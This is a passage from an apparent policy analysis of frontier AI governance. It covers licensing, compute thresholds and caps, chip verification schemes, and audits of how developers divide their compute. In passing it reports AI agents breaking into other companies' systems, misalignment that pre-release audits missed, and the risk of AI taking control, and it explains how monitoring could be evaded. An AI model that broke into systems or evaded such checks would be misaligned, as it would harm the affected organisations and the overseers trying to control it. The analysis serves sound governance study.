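The government didn't need compute records to find the developers either, because both companies had announced their models and were already talking to officials. Such records would be more useful for finding a developer that kept quiet. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. A rule requiring notice above 10^26 operations would fill some of those gaps.

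Regulators who select models by capability also act late. The June directive, for example, came after Fable 5 had reached the public. Belfield accepts that capability is the more direct measure of risk, but he prefers to start with compute because a dangerous model could be stolen or cause harm before the regulator learned what it could do.

### Delay

Companies object that a licence would slow them down. A 30-day wait with idle chips would cost Larkfield $72 million, or $2.4 million a day. Most developers could avoid much of this cost by applying while they prepare the training run and using the chips for smaller jobs while they wait. A delay after training is harder to avoid, and it also affects customers. OpenAI complained that the limited release of GPT-5.6 kept its best tools from people who defend computer systems.

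The usual way to limit delay is to give the regulator a deadline. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the withdrawn May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, that some in the industry wanted 14 days, and that the final order allows 30.

What happens when the regulator misses its deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal under which a federal centre must evaluate each frontier model but can't block it, and the developer may release the model if the centre doesn't finish in time. The institute says this requirement is only as strong as the centre's capacity. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, so a government team would need six or seven people working full time to do as much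 in 30 days. If ten applications arrived in the same month, an understaffed regulator would let some through unexamined. Treating a missed deadline as a refusal would prevent this, but developers would then be held back because the regulator lacked staff. A short extension that the regulator has to justify in writing seems better than automatic approval or automatic refusal.

### The advantage to large companies

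Licensing could also protect leading companies from competition. They already have lawyers, safety teams and contacts in government, while a new competitor would have to acquire all three before its first large training run. Secrecy adds to this advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out when the administration previewed its framework.

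Belfield's reply is that a high compute threshold exempts nearly everyone. Only a few companies can afford frontier runs, they carry out one or two a year, and the cost of complying would be a small fraction of the cost of development. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 give some support to this. The company spent more than 700,000 chip-hours, measured in A100 equivalents, on automated attempts to get past its safeguards. At 40% utilisation, that is about

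700,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP,

or 0.3% of the compute in a 10^26-operation run. The figure leaves out staff and outside testers, but it suggests that the compute for such tests would not keep a serious competitor out.

The reply will become less convincing as training gets cheaper and smaller companies cross the threshold. Tiers like those in the FRONTIER Act would help, because a new company could start with light duties and take on heavier ones as it grew.

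Having providers check licences also gives them an opportunity to obstruct rivals by refusing service over a licensing problem. Google and Amazon, for example, sell computing power to Anthropic and also develop competing models. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited because only a few very large customers would need checks, but those customers are the provider's main rivals in AI. The regulator could reduce the risk by keeping the licence register itself and allowing providers to refuse service only when the register shows no valid licence.

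### Political discretion

The events of June 2026 strengthened the objection that a government could use licences to reward friends and punish critics. The administration had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February, when the Defense Department began trying to designate the company a supply chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the export-control decision arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether safety or dislike of the company had motivated it. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security later told Congress that the action had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to (S&P Global, 2026).

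Conner imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delaying a model whose maker competes with a company in which the president's family has invested. He has no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders could not easily detect such a decision while the rules remain secret. The Commerce Department's testing centre is supposed to be independent, but its officials have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

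Some critics oppose any government checkpoint before release. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, argues that such a checkpoint would become a tool of political power, and it prefers voluntary testing. But GPT-5.6 was released late under an officially voluntary system, so leaving licensing out of the law did not prevent political control.

Conner and Anthropic both want legislation. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. American free-speech law may require some of these safeguards anyway. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether a model's parameters count as speech,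 but would build constitutional protections into any licensing system regardless. In a 1965 precedent on film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court ruled that a censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and submit to prompt court review.

A published compute threshold would limit officials' discretion over who has to apply for a licence. They could not demand an application from a company they dislike and excuse a friendly one that had used just as much compute. The threshold would not limit their discretion over decisions on those applications, which is where an official who wanted to punish a company would have the most opportunity to do so.

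### What counts as safe enough

To limit that discretion, the law would need a standard for granting licences. Belfield draws a comparison with rocket launches, which the US Federal Aviation Administration allows only if the expected number of public casualties is no more than 0.0001. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for an AI model, and Cotra, the METR researcher, doubts that there is yet a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

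In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic argued that no company can prevent every method of getting past a model's safeguards, and that if one narrow method justified a recall, all new frontier releases would stop. The government never published a limit on how many such methods would be acceptable or how serious they could be. As a result, when it lifted the controls, outsiders could not tell whether Fable 5 had met a standard or the two sides had reached a deal.

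Cybersecurity is probably the easiest place to begin. Just Security praises the executive order for starting work on a government benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous in this area, but criticises the administration for not making the review binding. Mayer Brown suggests the Commerce Department could publish the technical parameters that concern it, so developers know where the limits are. If the department published the full test, developers could train their models to do well on it or to score just below the limit. It could instead publish the type of test and the pass mark but keep the questions secret, as examination boards do.

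A regulator could rely more on security when deciding whether to permit training. Before the model exists, inspectors can check who has access to a data centre, attempt a break-in, and rate the security on a scale like RAND's. A forecast of the model's capabilities is much weaker grounds for refusal, because even the developer may be wrong about what the model will be able to do. A workable first licence might therefore require good security and a commitment to test the model at fixed points during training, and the regulator would wait for the test results before judging its capabilities.

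## The case for watching compute in place of developers

Licensing is difficult mainly because somebody has to decide whether a developer's model and safety practices are good enough. A regulator could avoid that decision by making rules only about chips and training runs, and checking compliance through the few firms that make and own chips. One argument for this approach is that there may soon be too many developers to examine. Another is that a limit on compute can work even if nobody knows how to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

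### Counting models and counting developers

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many released models would exceed various thresholds. They started from the total compute that AI uses, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest accounted for about 90% of training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. When they tested the method on 2020 to 2023, the true counts all fell within its 90% ranges.

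| Threshold | What the forecast counts | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | All models so far, at year's end | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | All models so far, at year's end | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Within a factor of 10 of the largest model | New models that year | 15 (6 to 29) | 15 (7 to 35) |

A fixed threshold captures more models every year, while a threshold that rises with the largest model captures a roughly constant number. Kumar and Manning estimate that number at about 7, 15 or 22 new models a year, depending on whether the threshold covers models within a factor of about 3, 10 or 30 of the largest. The table exaggerates the contrast because its first two rows are running totals. The medians imply about 34 new models above 10^26 operations in 2028, compared with 15 within a factor of about 10 of the largest.

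Later counts are consistent with the forecast but are only a weak test of it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models with at least 10^25 operations and another 22 that it could not rule out. Kumar and Manning had forecast 32 to 64 by the end of that year. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26, and one of those estimates is speculative. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but its alternative scenarios range from 10 to 80. Both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement is only weak evidence for either.

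The assumed growth rate may be too high. Kumar and Manning averaged a historical rate of 6.3-fold a year with a more cautious estimate of 3.4-fold, giving the latter three times the weight. In the cautious estimate, the stock of computing power grows 2.25-fold a year, and the rest of the growth comes from using a larger share of it for AI. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which fits the cautious estimate better. But the database leaves out many lesser-known models, so the true counts could be higher than the forecast.

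The number of developers matters more than the number of models to a regulator that examines companies. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. At the same ratio of 2.75 models per developer, the 165 models forecast for the end of 2028 would come from 60 developers. The real number will probably be lower, because the established companies keep adding models, but 60 is a useful figure for testing whether a regulator could cope.

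### The staffing sum

METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks and covered one question. Suppose that a full examination covers four questions of that size, on capabilities, safeguards, security and governance. Each developer has one examination a year, and an examiner works 45 weeks a year. Each developer then needs

4 × 27 ÷ 45 = 2.4 examiners.

Suppose also that compute monitoring takes five people at each of eight chokepoint firms. Three of them, ASML, TSMC and Nvidia, cover the machines, manufacturing and design behind most AI chips. The other five, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own most of the world's AI compute. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, the totals are:

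| Task | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Examining 12 developers | 29 | $9 million |
| Examining 60 developers | 144 | $43 million |
| Monitoring 8 chokepoint firms | 40 | $12 million |

On these figures, examining developers takes fewer staff than monitoring compute until there are about 17 developers. That threshold depends heavily on the size of the monitoring teams. With 15 people at each firm instead of five, monitoring would need 120 staff, and the two approaches would need the same number of staff at 50 developers.

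A government could probably assemble a team to monitor compute faster than a team to examine developers, and money is not the main obstacle to either. Examining all 60 developers would cost less than renting the chips for one run of 10^26 operations, but finding 144 people who can examine a frontier developer would be much harder than funding the work. Counting chips and checking invoices takes skills that customs officers and financial auditors already have.

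A relative threshold removes most of this advantage. If the regulator examined only developers of models within a factor of ten of the largest, it would cover 15 models a year under the median forecast. Even if every model came from a different company, the regulator would need 36 examiners, slightly fewer than the monitoring staff. At the top of the forecast range, with 35 models from 35 companies, it would need 84 examiners.

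The drawback is that many powerful models would go unexamined. Suppose the largest training run in 2028 uses 10^28 operations, so the threshold is 10^27. A model trained with 9 × 10^26 operations would escape examination despite using about twice as much compute as Grok-3, the largest model on Epoch AI's 2025 list. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which US developers don't have to disclose, so it might need compute providers' records just to set the threshold.

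The staffing comparison is also between two different jobs. The 40 monitors could find an undeclared training run, but they would not learn whether a safeguard works or who can copy a model's parameters. Most of the saving comes from no longer asking those questions. Compute monitoring can replace examinations only if the regulator has a rule under which the answers don't matter.

### Limits that inspectors can check by counting

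A cap on compute could be such a rule. If no one may train a model with more than 10^25 operations, an inspector only has to establish how many operations a developer used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a precedent from arms control, the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over how to interpret vaguer language.

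The best argument for a compute cap is that nobody can yet reliably judge the safety of advanced AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs. It rejects dangerous-capability tests as the main trigger because they can't find dangers nobody has thought of. Anthropic's experience supports this reasoning, since its pre-release audits did not reveal the misalignment behind its 2026 test incidents. A cap would have applied to those models regardless of the audit results.

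Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would ideally have an international body approve a safety case for each dangerous project. They use training compute as a substitute because AI safety is not yet understood well enough to do this. On this view, a compute cap makes sense because examiners know too little to judge safety cases, and governments could relax it as they learn more.

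The simplest cap limits how much compute a company or country may own. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that inspectors could verify compliance without knowing what any chip is doing. Inspectors would ask for a declaration of all large clusters and then look for undeclared ones. By contrast, verifying a rule on how a company divides its compute between research and other uses would require information from inside the company.

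But a limit on ownership restricts the speed of training more than its total size. Suppose the limit is 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second at 40% utilisation. A patient developer could still complete a run of 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 25 million seconds,

or about 290 days. To limit the size of individual training runs, inspectors have to know how the developer used its chips.

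### How inspectors could verify a training cap

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a three-part system for this purpose. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind.

Software built into each chip occasionally records the part of a model's parameters that the chip holds in memory. These snapshots act as fingerprints of the training that took place. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Governments also track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody can secretly stockpile them.

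An inspector chooses some of the developer's chips at random and reads their snapshots. For each snapshot, the developer must supply a transcript of the training that explains it. The two sides then check that this training would have produced the snapshot, using a method that protects the developer's secrets. If the developer broke the cap, it would have snapshots it could explain only by revealing the forbidden run.

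Because the system relies on sampling, inspectors don't need to read every chip. Suppose the cap is 10^25 operations and Larkfield AI has 100,000 chips, of which it secretly uses 2,000 for a forbidden run. At 40% utilisation, the run takes about 145 days. If inspectors then check 150 chips at random, the chance that they miss all of the 2,000 is

0.98^150 ≈ 0.05.

They therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, if each of those chips saved a snapshot during the run. If Larkfield used more chips to finish sooner, a random sample would be more likely to include one of them.

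Shavit presents the design as a set of problems for researchers to solve, and the design has limits even if they succeed. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. The system would not cover small training runs on consumer hardware. It also could not stop anyone from copying an existing forbidden model.

MIRI's researchers have looked for methods that depend less on new chips. One of the most promising, according to Scher and Thiergart, is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips can communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection is enough for a model to receive questions and send answers, but not for the constant exchange of updates that a large training run needs. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment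 but not access to the code. This could be more robust than workload classification, which a government determined to cheat might fool.

Baker and colleagues combine several methods so that one failure doesn't defeat the whole system. They describe six layers of verification:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
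- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, though their effectiveness is uncertain. Even a rule only about compute would therefore depend at first on what employees are willing to tell investigators.

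Barnett and colleagues' 2025 paper on halting dangerous AI still lists evaluations, inspections and whistleblowers, but one of its plans comes closer to replacing developer oversight entirely. Under a moratorium on chip production, governments would only have to confirm that factories were making no new advanced AI chips, and rival states could check this for themselves. Barnett and colleagues think this might delay dangerous AI by decades. But existing chips would stay in use, so the moratorium would work only if there were too few of them to train a dangerous model.

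### What the proposals allow below the cap

A cap can replace examinations only if everything it permits is safe enough without an examination. Proposals for international agreements differ widely on how high such a cap can be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals. Four specify a cap, including the two already described. The other two are *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, both from 2025.

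| Proposal | Bans training above | Rules below the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | No second threshold |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | Licences above 10^25 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | Licences above 10^25 |

The highest caps are a thousand times the lowest. Three of the four proposals also have a second threshold, above which developers need permission or supervision.

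The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the strictest, and its rules are intrusive even below the cap. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to report it in advance and give a new international body access to all its training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the data centre. They would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. The international body could ask for copies of the model during training and halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour.

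It could also authorise runs above the cap for self-driving cars, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. Somebody would then have to judge whether a medical model is safe enough to exempt, and a cap was supposed to avoid that kind of decision. A treaty without exemptions would avoid it, but would also forbid useful models that pose little danger. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list all used at least ten times as much compute as the cap would allow.

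Al Ramiah and colleagues propose no second threshold, but their plan would still require tests. Experts would revise the cap whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. Developers below the cap might not have to pass a safety examination, but the experts would have to test some of their models to check whether the cap was still low enough.

Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might prove that a model used fewer than a certain number of operations, but that it takes a separate analysis to establish that such a model is not dangerous. A cap moves that analysis from each developer to whoever sets the cap. This saves a great deal of work, but a mistake in the cap affects every developer at once.

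### A cap that has to keep falling

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives two conditions for a training cap to work. Training an advanced model must require a large cluster that governments can monitor, and models below the cap must remain harmless. More efficient training methods undermine both conditions.

Even a cap with a tenfold safety margin would soon be out of date. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by two-thirds each year, the margin lasts about two years. At the highest estimate, a 60-fold yearly reduction, it lasts about seven months. After that, governments have to lower the cap or accept that it permits dangerous models.

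Lowering the cap makes it harder to enforce, because smaller facilities can then exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten analysed how easily governments could find hidden data centres of different sizes. The table combines their findings with the number of H100-class chips needed to reach each cap in 29 days at 40% utilisation.

| Cap | Chips that reach it in 29 days | How easily governments could find them |
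|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 10,000 | Satellites can usually spot the cooling equipment |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | The cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10^23 | 100 | The chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive features |

These findings assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the chips. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They note that their estimate for satellites rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. An owner trying to avoid detection could also use fewer chips for longer, or spread the work over several sites.

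Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about tracking new chips, because the supply chain is narrow. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC dominates advanced packaging. Monitoring declared data centres also remains feasible as the cap falls, although it becomes more expensive. The weakest part is finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could trace many of the rest, but that perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

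Governments could try to slow the fall by restricting research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues consider this necessary, partly because progress sometimes comes in sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold. To enforce the restrictions, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and collect intelligence on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such work. A system meant to avoid looking inside AI companies would then monitor individual scientists, including some who had never trained a large model.

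### Models that already exist

A training cap also does little to control models that are already trained. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, so the models are easy to copy, and a government could hardly prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Governments would have to monitor even small clusters to control a dangerous model after training.

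The plan Barnett analyses would let people keep using existing models, on the assumption that none is catastrophically dangerous. That assumption is debatable in December 2026. METR's disputed estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is evidence against it, because Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a directly dangerous one. Anthropic's own judgement that an earlier model could help people make biological or chemical weapons is also evidence against the assumption.

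If governments halted all large training runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 would still be in use. Compute inspectors could confirm that Anthropic was not training a successor, but somebody else would have to check whether Fable's safeguards worked and whether the right organisations had access to Mythos. A halt would make those checks easier, because new models would not arrive every few months and examiners could spend longer on each one.

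A cap introduced in 2020, before any of these models existed, might have been a much better replacement for examinations. Barnett similarly argues for acting early, mainly to preserve governments' ability to restrain AI later. His proposal deserves support even from people who expect examinations to continue, because tracking chips now would help enforce a future halt or licensing system.

### The nuclear comparison

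Supporters of compute verification often compare it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the agency checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian nuclear material to make them. Shavit points out that the same type of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Governments could not ban the equipment without losing nuclear power, so they agreed to inspections. He hopes that inspecting chips could similarly allow beneficial AI while preventing dangerous training.

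Baker and colleagues borrow a more specific idea from the agency. Its inspectors check whether a country's declaration is correct (the declared material is where the country says it is) and complete (the country has no undeclared material). For AI, inspectors would check that declared chips did what their owner reported and that no clusters were hidden.

But these inspections were never meant to show that a reactor is safe. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has separate rules for accounting for nuclear material and for licensing reactors, and complying with one set doesn't satisfy the other. Part 74 of its regulations requires companies to keep track of their material, while Part 50 requires a company seeking a reactor licence to analyse possible accidents and show how its design would deal with them.

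The Fukushima disaster shows why both are necessary. Japan's nuclear material was under IAEA safeguards when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011. The station lost power for cooling, and three reactors melted down. A perfect inventory of its uranium would not have revealed that the sea wall was too low or that the backup generators could flood. Similarly, a perfect record of Larkfield's chip-hours would not reveal that its biology filter was easy to bypass.

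In some respects the comparison is too generous to compute monitoring. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, and better engineering does not cut that amount to a third each year. Inspectors can weigh plutonium or measure uranium's enrichment months after production. A chip looks the same before and after a forbidden training run, which is why Shavit's system needs snapshots and transcripts. Theft also reduces a stock of plutonium, whereas someone can steal a model by copying it and leave the original untouched.

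A physical test can distinguish uranium for a power station from uranium for a bomb, but no similar test exists for computation. Shavit acknowledges that training a beneficial model requires the same hardware as training a criminal one, and that the two differ at most in their code and data. To tell them apart, inspectors have to examine the code, the data or the finished model.

Governments could probably track new AI chips more easily than nuclear material, because many countries have uranium in the ground but only one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. They would then know who was able to train a large model, but they would still need something like reactor licensing to decide who could be trusted to run such a model.

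## Auditing how a developer divides its compute

A cap on training covers only part of what a developer does with its chips. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs use a small fraction of companies' research and development compute. In late 2026, researchers at the AI Futures Project proposed limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable, whether through training or experiments. Outsiders can't measure that share, so the monitoring would have to take place inside the company.

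Lifland calls the basic tool a verified compute allocation disclosure. Each company would regularly report how much of its compute went to AI research, safety research and customers, and outside auditors would check the report.

### The Pacing the Frontier letter

The proposal responds to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by July 28, 2026. The letter urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives and wanted the tools to exist in case a slowdown became necessary. The letter did not ask companies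 to slow down immediately.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Its agents had also broken into Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI supported the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes its statement that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world needs to pace it.

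In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Days later, the company published its own compute figures and described compute as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested in August that companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposed moving resources away from automated AI research only if that research passed a threshold for severe risk. Larsen and Dean's November plan has the most detailed account of how to check compliance with such rules.

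### From job logs to a published total

Larsen and Dean would start by having the company log every job on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, chip type and time. Entries for research jobs also include the job's owner, code and datasets, and links to any AI agents that started the job or that it started. Entries for inference list the model, the user and the number of tokens processed. They also include a transcript, unless the company has agreed with the customer not to keep one.

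The company then converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Suppose Larkfield replaces 20,000 of its 100,000 chips with a newer type that does 2.5 times as much work per hour. It uses all the new chips for capability research and the rest for customers. By chip-hours alone, capability research takes 20% of Larkfield's compute. After weighting, the share is

(20,000 × 2.5) ÷ (20,000 × 2.5 + 80,000) ≈ 38%.

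The right weight is debatable, because a new chip may be much faster than an old one at training but only slightly faster at serving customers. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that such technical ambiguities can create loopholes in compute-based rules. Larsen and Dean would require companies to publish their conversion ratios, so outsiders could at least see whether a company had chosen favourable ones.

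Next, an AI classifier and human reviewers sort the jobs. Capability work includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these. It also includes work that improves both safety and capabilities. The company separately estimates how much compute was idle, for example because chips were broken or newly delivered.

An outside auditor would check the results, and the company would publish them, perhaps every two weeks. The report would give the share of compute used for each type of work, the method, the likely error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capability work.

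Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with two invented disclosures, one from a company developing AI at full speed and one from the same company after it has moved compute elsewhere:

| Use of compute | Full speed | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
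| Non-capability research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows are the company's capability work, which falls from 66% of its compute to 20%. Larsen and Dean count some customer use as capability work because a company can train its next model on the conversations. Compute for customers more than doubles, so the company could still earn money from chips it moved from research.

The full-speed column is close to the one real figure available. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). In the illustration, non-capability research takes 4 of the 68 research points, which is also about 6%. However, the two categories may not cover the same work, and Anthropic measured only one week. Anthropic says its numbers would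 likely change if developers coordinated on a slowdown.

### How much slower research would get

A cut from 66% to 20% leaves about 30% of the original compute for capability work, but progress would probably fall by less than that. In the equation Tadepalli used to analyse Anthropic's acceleration, progress depends on research compute raised to the power of 0.45. If researchers' labour stayed the same, progress would continue at

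0.30^0.45 ≈ 0.58,

or 58% of its earlier speed. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because AI agents now do part of the labour and would have to run on the same reduced compute.

Growth in the company's total compute would also weaken the cap. If Larkfield's compute tripled in a year, 20% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, nearly as much as the company used for capability work before the cut. A percentage cap therefore has to fall as total compute grows to keep research at the slower pace.

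Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever more capable AI, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking control, and would use it to set up a more durable system. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any one detail.

### The estimate of 6% error

Larsen and Dean don't expect the basic method to work during a real slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They identify seven ways to falsify the accounts between when a job is logged and when the total is published. They add auditing measures to counter these, which they argue could limit the remaining error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditor. This figure is a forecast, and nobody has measured the error in practice.

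Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the cap. If the error is 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capability work might be using 26%, almost a third more. That would weaken the slowdown, but an auditor could still easily tell the company from one using 66%. Under the August proposal, which left at most 5% for capability work, the possible error would be larger than the whole allowance.

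A small amount of hidden compute could also be very useful to a company that used it for the right experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements to training methods used in two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. He doubted that compute caps alone would do much to slow this kind of progress. But he found that the compute needed to develop the more compute-intensive improvements was doubling every year, so a given amount of hidden compute should become less useful.

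### Why other kinds of slowdown would need the records

Lifland argues that almost any slowdown short of switching off the chips would depend on these records, even if its rules didn't mention compute. A company could use chips that nobody is checking to do whatever the rules forbid. Auditors would therefore need to confirm that the company is using the chips they know about as it reports, and that it isn't using any others.

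One such rule would make companies wait, for example nine months, before using a new model for their own AI research, so that it could not immediately speed up work on its successor. Auditors would have to check that no internal job was running a model still in its waiting period. They would also have to separate internal from external use, since staff could otherwise get research help from the version sold to customers, or from a competitor's model.

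Another rule would require a company to get approval before a large training run. This works only if the company can't train a model on chips the approval system doesn't cover. The same applies to safeguards, because a company could monitor its AI agents carefully on the chips it had declared but not on its other chips.

Lifland makes a stronger case for a complete inventory of chips and jobs than for dividing them into capability research, safety research and customers. To enforce approval for training runs, an auditor needs a list of every large job but doesn't have to decide whether a small experiment was safety research. Lifland considers this objection and replies that delaying training runs is a poor way to slow AI. Researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay, and the company would apply them all at once when it got permission to train. He calls this build-up a software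 overhang. Other countries might also steal the unused methods. To prevent the overhang, a regulator would have to limit experiments, so it would need to know which jobs were capability research.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, would rather restrict internal use of new models than reallocate compute. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, reply that compute caps are about as good or slightly better, and that combining the two would be best. A cap slows research immediately, while a delay to internal use has more effect in the long term.

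*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on limits based partly on a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its main training run. A company would not cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss figures in response but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would miss much of the recent improvement in models. A limit on loss would also face Lifland's problem, since a company could train a model that it never measured or declared.

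### Where safety research ends

Many research projects make a model both safer and more useful. Suppose Larkfield develops a method for finding mistakes in a model's reasoning. It could use the method to catch deception or to train a model to be better at math, and the chip-hours would be the same.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that nobody can draw this boundary exactly. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss some capability research, and they would not spend much effort on activities that use little compute. If the definition proved too hard to apply, they suggest widening it to include the safety research and product development it leaves out. At the extreme, it would cover everything a company did, which would be easy to enforce, but the company would then gain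 nothing by moving compute from capability research to safety.

Publishing the work is another way to discourage mislabelling. Under the August proposal by Lifland and colleagues, a company would publish all the code and results from its safety compute, with limited exceptions, so auditors would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety. If Larkfield disguised a valuable new training method as safety research, it would have to give the method to its competitors.

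The random sample in the November plan is less demanding. Suppose Larkfield has mislabelled a tenth of its non-capability compute. If an auditor picks 30 projects at random, in proportion to their compute, the chance of missing all the mislabelled ones is

0.9^30 ≈ 0.04.

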